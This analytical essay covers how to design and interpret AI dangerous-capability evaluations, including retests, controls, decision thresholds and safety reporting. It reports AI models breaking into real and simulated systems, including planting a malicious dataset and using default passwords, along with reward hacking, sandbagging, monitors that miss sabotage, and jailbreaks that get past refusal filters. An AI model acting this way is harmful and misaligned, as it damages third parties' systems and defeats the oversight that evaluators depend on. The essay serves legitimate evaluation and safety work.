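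Those figures assume that the test would have recorded a success. If a masking error such as a broken target makes success impossible, more runs won't make the test severe. Evaluators can check for this by running the test on a model that they know has the ability or behaviour, as a positive control.

Anthropic's simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face included such a control. The company gave each model a capture-the-flag task, where the goal was to find a secret, that it could not complete honestly. The only route to the secret went through a simulated software server and then a simulated Hugging Face, where the model could plant a malicious dataset and use what the dataset leaked to read private data. Eight production models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward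 hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task to earn its reward. That variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

The 38% rate makes the production models' zeros more informative because it shows that a model could complete the attack in this environment and that the grader would detect it. A broken test therefore can't explain the zeros. The uncertainty around the 38%, roughly 26% to 52%, is about what 50 runs would give. If each production model also had about 50 runs, one that attacks 5% of the time would still have had about an 8% chance of scoring zero.

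However, Anthropic deliberately made the attack simple to measure willingness, and other agents had left notes in the simulation on how to do it. The zeros therefore don't show whether the production models have the skill to carry out a harder attack. They also don't cover every kind of willingness, since Anthropic told the models that they were in a cybersecurity evaluation and its control had learned one bad behavior. The test might miss a model that attacks for some other reason, or only when it thinks its target is real.

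A control for skill has to be able to do something about as difficult as the task in question. Password-locked models show why. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew the ability was there, so they could check whether an elicitation method recovered it.

These models were easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had done so through prompting and further training. Success on a model that almost any method would unlock is weak evidence that a method is strong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about its own good results with further training, because abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that hide them for other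 reasons. It tested only ten models with one team of investigators, too few to estimate a detection rate.

A control can also fail in the opposite way. If the training meant to hide an ability destroys it instead, the evaluators will blame a good method for missing an ability that no longer exists. They need to confirm that the control still has the ability.

The grader needs its own control. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of the monitors it uses to look for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it had access to the model's reasoning and treated the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A retest that used the monitor with the reasoning included to look for break-ins could have produced a clean result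 for a run in which the model attacked real systems. Evaluators can easily check for this problem by giving the grader the transcript that raised the original flag.

### A retest for one flag

In the earlier case, a technician leaves the practice network open and the model enters a company's server through an unchanged default password. This already shows that the model can guess default passwords. The evaluators still need to learn whether it can find and exploit a software weakness as difficult as the one on the practice server, and whether it will attack a stranger's system again.

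They write the plan down before the first run. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations in this way. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the retest | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Skilled users with the listed tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, but without the weights, succeed on fewer than 2% of attempts against servers like these |
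| Containment | A separate team confirms that nothing on the network can reach the outside world |
| Skill test | A version of the flagged model without refusals or filters makes one attempt on each of 150 servers, which engineers vary in software, layout and weakness |
| Elicitation | The model gets standard hacking tools, training on other practice servers, clear authorisation and feedback on each answer |
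| Larger budget | The model attempts 15 more servers with 200 million tokens each, and the grader records partial progress in every run |
| Conduct test | The flagged version, unchanged and with its original prompt, runs 50 times with a route to an imitation company open and 50 times with it closed |
| Controls | A script solves every server, an agent that does nothing fails every server, and a model known to have the skill attempts 30 of them |
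| Grader check | The grader reads the flagged transcript and several staged break-ins, with and without the model's reasoning |
| Scoring | Any confirmed break-in through a software weakness defeats the claim, and the evaluators replace runs that end in a refusal or a crash, up to a limit set in advance |

The evaluators look at the controls first. If the capable model never succeeds on its 30 servers, they repair the test before they look at the flagged model's results. If they saw a clean result first, they might be tempted to accept it and explain away the control's failure.

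With 150 different servers, the result doesn't depend on a single server that may be too hard for the model. If the servers are a fair sample of their kind, failure on all 150 puts the average success rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The limit of 50 million tokens is high by past standards, but the models AISI tested were still improving at that limit. If the flagged model gets noticeably further in the 200-million-token runs, the evaluators should describe the 50-million-token result as incomplete.

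The evaluators test two versions of the model for different purposes. They have trained the first to bring out its skill, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what the original would choose to do. The second is the original model, which was flagged. If it attacks the imitation company in 15 of the 50 open runs, the model's conduct is a serious problem for the developer, even if the skill test finds no dangerous capability.

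How far a clean skill test should lower the evaluators' concern depends on how much they trust their elicitation. After the break-in through a default password, the probability that the model had the harder skill was 0.26. Suppose that "capable" now means a success rate of at least 2%, and keep the earlier 0.02 chance of a false flag. If the evaluators were certain that their elicitation was good enough, the retest would catch a model at that threshold about 95% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability to about 0.02. If they think there is a 20% chance that their methods would miss the ability altogether, a clean result lowers it only to about 0.08. Another 150 runs with the same methods would then achieve little, and the evaluators would learn more from a different team or a new approach.

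### What if perfect elicitation is impossible?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that no test of this kind can establish an upper limit on a model's ability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. It cites a set of tasks that involve exploiting a common type of software weakness. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on only 5% of them. With better software around it, it succeeded on 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

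The evaluators in the invented case can accept all of this, because their claim is about what skilled users can achieve with certain tools and a certain budget. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% correctly measured the model in its first setup, and it remained correct for that setup after someone built a better one. The only mistake would have been to say that the model could never do more. Wallace and colleagues likewise had no proof that they had found the limit of gpt-oss, but they could say what one well-funded attempt had produced.

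A limited claim of this sort can be enough when the concern is human misuse. According to the same critique, evaluators then need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out, but they must be better at bringing them out than the attackers are. It is plausible that evaluators are better at this than amateurs, but much less plausible that they are better than a government with its own experts. The claim also becomes less useful over time, as attackers find new methods and computation gets cheaper.

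The reply is much weaker for a model that might cause harm on its own. Such a model could use an ability that evaluators failed to elicit, so a limit based on what people achieved with it may not apply. The evaluators who tested the 150 servers would have good evidence about what a skilled user could do with the model at that budget, but considerably less about what it might do by itself.

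## What should evaluators decide and report while doubt remains?

A developer usually has to decide what to do with a flagged model before anyone knows whether it has the dangerous capability. Waiting is also a decision, because in the meantime people are either using the model or doing without it.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A simple rule compares what a precaution costs with what it can be expected to save. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the loss that the precaution would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the precaution. The developer should take the precaution when

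p × L > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / L. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the line is at 5%.

For the evaluators whose grader passed every run, five clean retests left a 4% probability that the model had the dangerous capability if the retests were independent, and 15% if they all shared a blind spot. The precaution is worth taking only above 5%, so the decision depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

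The evaluators will seldom be sure which of these is true, and a small doubt is enough to change the decision. If they think there is even a 5% chance that the retests shared a blind spot, the probability of the capability rises just above the threshold.

The size of the possible loss matters as well:

| Loss prevented, as a multiple of the cost | Line | Five independent retests (4%) | Five retests with one blind spot (15%) |
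|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | No precaution | No precaution |
| 20 | 5% | No precaution | Precaution |
| 100 | 1% | Precaution | Precaution |

The evaluators need to settle the question of independence only if the loss is between about 7 and 22 times the cost, because outside that range the answer wouldn't change their decision.

A developer can also choose between precautions. Suppose that releasing a capable model unprotected would cause a loss of 100. Postponing the release until further tests are complete costs 5 and prevents all of the loss. A filter against hacking requests costs 1 and prevents 60 of it. The expected total for each option is its cost plus the expected loss that it leaves:

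| Option | Expected total at 4% | Expected total at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Release with no precaution | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Release with the filter | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Postpone the release | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The developer should postpone the release if the probability is 15%, but release the model with the filter if it is 4%. A probability too low to justify a delay can still justify a less drastic measure.

The rule gives a poor answer if developers count only their own losses, because they pay for a delay but other people bear most of the harm from an attack. A company that expected to bear a quarter of the loss would set its threshold at 20% instead of 5%, and would release the model unprotected even if the retests shared a blind spot.

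Nobody can estimate L well for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the guess for L is large enough, the rule would justify almost any precaution for almost any model, including models that no test has flagged. Developers limit this problem by setting capability levels in advance, with precautions for each level. They still have to decide what to do when they can't tell whether a model has reached one.

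### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In several cases since 2025, developers have treated a model as having reached a level because they could not show that it hadn't.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The question was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

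Anthropic's policy required the company to show that the capability was absent, not that it was present. Anthropic had to apply the stricter standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The policy also allowed Anthropic to remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it "High" for biological and chemical risk, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been close to the "High" threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over it. A developer that compares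 each model only with its predecessor could miss this. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI used a more explicit test to rate GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that every severe cyberattack of the relevant kinds had required: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI set a benchmark and a threshold for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

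OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for "High" cyber capability, partly because the practice networks had no defenders. It could not rule the capability out, so it applied the safeguards. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes "High" as a conservative position. In Irregular's own tests, the model did well on individual tasks but completed none of the long attack scenarios.

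Requiring a model to meet every benchmark's threshold before it receives the rating guards well against rating an incapable model as capable, but much less well against missing a capable one. Suppose there are three benchmarks, and each correctly passes a capable model 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 14% of capable models would then miss the rating. An error that masks the capability on a single benchmark could also make a capable model miss it, so evaluators should check a missed threshold as carefully as a passed one.

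OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra went from suspicion to a finding in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High". It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

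On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known weaknesses into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious weaknesses that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown weaknesses. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system.

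OpenAI's response to the suspect benchmark is a good model for evaluators who find a crediting error. OpenAI looked for the same ability in a setting where leaked answers were less likely to help, rather than discarding the perfect score as contaminated and returning to its earlier estimate.

If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter requirements could have continued for another 25 days. But one confirmed case doesn't show how often such precautions are right, and OpenAI itself judged the result.

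### The argument from inability

An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. A developer relies on this argument when it attributes a flagged test result to a setup error and releases the model after a retest raises no flag.

Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit example for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

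1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined both steps in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They challenge the first by pointing to disasters that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes.

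These examples weaken the argument less than they seem to. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, and DeepMind has elsewhere used a much higher standard. Because both cases were accidents, they also don't show that a model could deliberately cause severe harm without hiding its intentions. They do count against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, because they show that ordinary checks can let through a single disastrous change.

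The criticism of the second step is stronger. Barrett and colleagues found that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the two abilities in actual use. The tests were narrow and partly overlapped, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

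The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison in Bayes' rule. They chose not to publish numbers because they considered the required estimates too subjective. That is a fair objection to a decision rule that needs a probability, but evaluators can partly address it by giving a range of probabilities and checking whether the decision changes within that range. For the five retests, the range was 4% to 15%, and the decision changed within it.

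The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged the argument as if a release depended on it.

Inability arguments also hold only for a limited time. Barrett and colleagues note that developers are working to give their models some of the abilities the models must lack for these arguments to hold, because those abilities make products more useful. They recommend stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

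Developers try to address this by retesting at intervals and setting warning thresholds below the dangerous level. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart counter that a warning sign need not appear before the ability it is meant to predict. The two might appear together, or the gap between them might be shorter than the interval between tests. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might also gain the missing skill from information in its prompt.

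Another common complaint is that developers publish scores without explaining why those scores support the conclusion. In the biology results for ChatGPT agent, for example, every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% on one virology test. On a test of laboratory protocols, every model fell short of the median expert's 42%. On a third test, all of them beat a strong PhD-level expert but none matched the experts' combined answers. A reader can't tell from these comparisons which scores would mean that a model could help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI did better with the three cyber thresholds for GPT-5.3-Codex, explaining that missing any one of them would have led to a different rating.

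In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its "AI R&D-4" threshold, which concerns a model's ability to do AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule the threshold out. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic's policy requires the company to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them.

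### The argument from safeguards

A developer that can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability can assume the model has it and argue that safeguards make the model safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) takes this approach for Astra, which the company released on 3 September with stronger protections. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

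For a flagged model, this means evaluators don't have to settle what the original test showed. It also makes some tests easier to interpret. If evaluators know the underlying model can break into a server but the finished product never does so when asked, they can rule out lack of skill as the reason.

But a safeguard argument usually depends on a null result too. The developer searches for ways around the safeguards and reports finding few or none. Like a capability test, this search has limited sensitivity, so testers can miss a method that attackers later find.

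Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 included separate models that read requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. They were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for these, and they found a small number that were potentially effective. The company believes it fixed those weaknesses and aims to respond to newly found jailbreaks within days or weeks, but it can't count how many remain.

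Astra's refusals are also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. Even then, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model. This isn't an estimate of how often attacks succeed, because real attempts are related to one another and OpenAI has filters and account monitoring behind the refusals, but it shows why the company can't rely on refusals alone.

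Safeguards also work only where the developer has put them. The Claude models that broke into real companies were running without the product's filters, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without them too. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop theft by criminals and other non-state groups, so theft by well-resourced governments remains a danger.

A developer can reasonably argue both that the model probably lacks the capability and that the safeguards would probably stop its misuse. Both claims would have to be wrong for people to be harmed. Combining them helps less if both depend on the same team or method, because one oversight could invalidate both.

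### What does caution cost?

Precautions delay useful work, and developers have begun to report how much. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and early tests of Astra caused alarm, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says the new security work came at great cost and delayed research, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. No outside body has checked these figures.

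OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Keeping a capable model from defenders also reduces safety, because attackers can still exploit weaknesses that the defenders could have found.

False alarms can also make people less careful. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. A reviewer who assumed every alarm was false would be right more than 90% of the time but would miss every harmful run.

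Earlier false alarms may also have led reviewers at Anthropic to dismiss real problems. By spring 2026, its monitors were flagging faulty training tasks faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't attribute the mistakes to earlier false alarms, but it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

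A precaution can also remain in place after the doubt that prompted it has gone. OpenAI applied the cautious biology rating to ChatGPT agent, then to GPT-5 on the same grounds, and was still applying it to GPT-5.3-Codex seven months after the first decision. The rating may well be right for the newer models, since they are more capable. But if every new model gets the same rating, it no longer serves as a warning about any particular model, and the company has less reason to find out whether it is correct.

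These are good reasons to count everything lost through a precaution, including what users lose, but they don't justify ignoring a flag. They also favour quick inquiries. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 1 for each month it lasts and would prevent a loss of 20 if the model has the capability. If the evaluators can finish the retest in a month, a 5% chance that the model has the capability is enough to justify waiting. If they need six months, the threshold rises to 30%.

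If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary while a model is running, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that anything is wrong. An inquiry into a flagged test needs more time, but it can also default to a pause when the case is unclear.

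### When can the inquiry close?

An inquiry can close with a finding that the model has the capability, as it did for Astra. Evaluators need to do more to rule the capability out. They should first show that the configuration error could have produced the flagged result, and reproduce that result if they can. They then need a clean retest of the same model version, with controls that show the test could have detected the capability. Finally, the remaining probability that the model has the capability should be below the threshold they set beforehand.

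How sensitive the retest has to be depends on how much of the original evidence survives. With a line of 5% and the earlier 2% chance of a false flag, a single clean retest would need the following sensitivity:

| What the evaluators found | Probability before the retest | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| The grader passed every run | 0.20 | 80% |
| The grader passed 30% of failed runs | 0.39 | 92% |
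| An access error, with a real break-in of similar difficulty | 0.90 | 99.5% |

The first figure is hard to reach but possible. No realistic test of an AI model could reach the last, because evaluators can't be 99.5% sure that their methods would bring out the ability. After a real break-in of that difficulty, the developer should normally accept that the model has the capability and focus on safeguards.

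A retest can fall short of even the first figure without anyone noticing. If it catches a capable model 95% of the time when the elicitation works, but there is a 20% chance that the elicitation doesn't work, its overall sensitivity is 76%. A clean result would then leave a probability of about 6% that the model has the capability, which is slightly too high to close the inquiry.

The evaluators should also set a date for the decision. If the probability is still above the threshold on that date, they should keep the precaution in place and report the question as open. Without a date, they could leave the flag "under investigation" indefinitely, without accepting or resolving it.

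### What the report should contain

A reader of the report should be able to redo the reasoning and reach a different conclusion. This is what it might contain for the practice-server case, in which the model entered a company's server through a default password and then broke into none of 150 test servers:

| What the report states | Example |
|---|---|
| The original result | In one run of ten, the model left the practice network and entered a real company's server through a default password |
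| The fault and the evidence for it | Network logs show that a route to the internet had been open since 3 March, and the model used an imitation of that route again inside containment |
| The affected runs | All 240 runs on the network since 3 March, including those with clean results |
| The retest and its sensitivity | No break-in through a software weakness on 150 servers, while a model known to have the skill succeeded on 24 of 30 |
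| The remaining doubt | A success rate below 2% with the listed tools and budget, at 95% confidence, and a probability of 0.02 to 0.08 that the model has the harder skill |
| The decision | The upper figure is above the 5% line, so the release waits for a retest by a second team |
| What would reopen a closed inquiry | A better elicitation method, another fault in the same setup, or a similar attack by the model in ordinary use |

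Evaluators should keep the original result on record even if the error seems to explain it fully. The explanation may turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of the Claude intrusions did. Keeping the result also lets readers see whether a developer blames the setup every time a test result is alarming. After an access error, the report should discuss the model's conduct separately from its skill.

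Readers learn more from the range of 0.02 to 0.08 than from a single figure. The estimate is 0.02 assuming the elicitation was good enough, and 0.08 allowing a 20% chance that it wasn't. A reader who trusts the evaluators' methods less can see which way to adjust.

Published safety reports already disclose some faults of this kind. SecureBio, an outside group, tested ChatGPT agent on two sets of biology questions just as the system's behaviour seemed to change. The agent began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long search, and it scored below an older model. OpenAI's system card describes this change alongside the scores, so readers know not to treat them as a measure of what the system can do. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one hacking benchmark because of technical problems.

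The report also has to explain how the evaluators scored refusals. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, it counts refused answers as correct, so that refusals can't make the model look less able than it is. Treating them as missing data would give a better estimate of the success rate. OpenAI's method is safer when the aim is not to overlook a capability, but a reader who doesn't know about it could misread the score.

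### Who checks the report?

Evaluators who built the test, or work for the company that built the model, have reasons to accept a harmless explanation. Outside reviewers can look for gaps in that explanation. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks and the weakest evidence before they read the developer's assessment, because otherwise they tend to adopt the developer's assumptions. They also suggest that developers show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers under agreed conditions, and tell the public that such evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument.

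Their review took six people about one day a week for three months. Working full time, the same people could do that much work in under three weeks, which is less than the 25 days between OpenAI's two announcements about Astra. But a review might not go that fast, because waiting for a developer's answers may take up much of the time.

Even a careful report can turn out to be wrong. Evaluators may discover months after publication that a network was open or a grader was faulty, and the fault may show up in another customer's test. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same underlying problem in one test scenario. A developer whose own runs had looked normal would have had no reason to check them unless someone told it about the problem.

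A column in SC Media proposes that companies' contracts require testing firms to keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. The firm would have to notify a customer of any serious fault in a setup used for that customer's runs, even if the fault emerged in someone else's test. The customer could also ask the firm to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

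The last of these rights is of little use without the first. If the firm has deleted its logs or never recorded which version a run used, it can only try to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the network is set up as intended, and to confirm that the task can be solved. If the partners keep the dated results, they will have part of the record and can later narrow down when a fault began and which runs it affected.

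A contract protects only the companies that sign it, but customers, regulators and other researchers may also have relied on the published result, and they need to know about the fault. The developer should add a dated correction to the original report that lists the affected results and states whether each had made the model look dangerous or safe. Correcting results that made the model look safe matters most, because people may already be using the model based on them.
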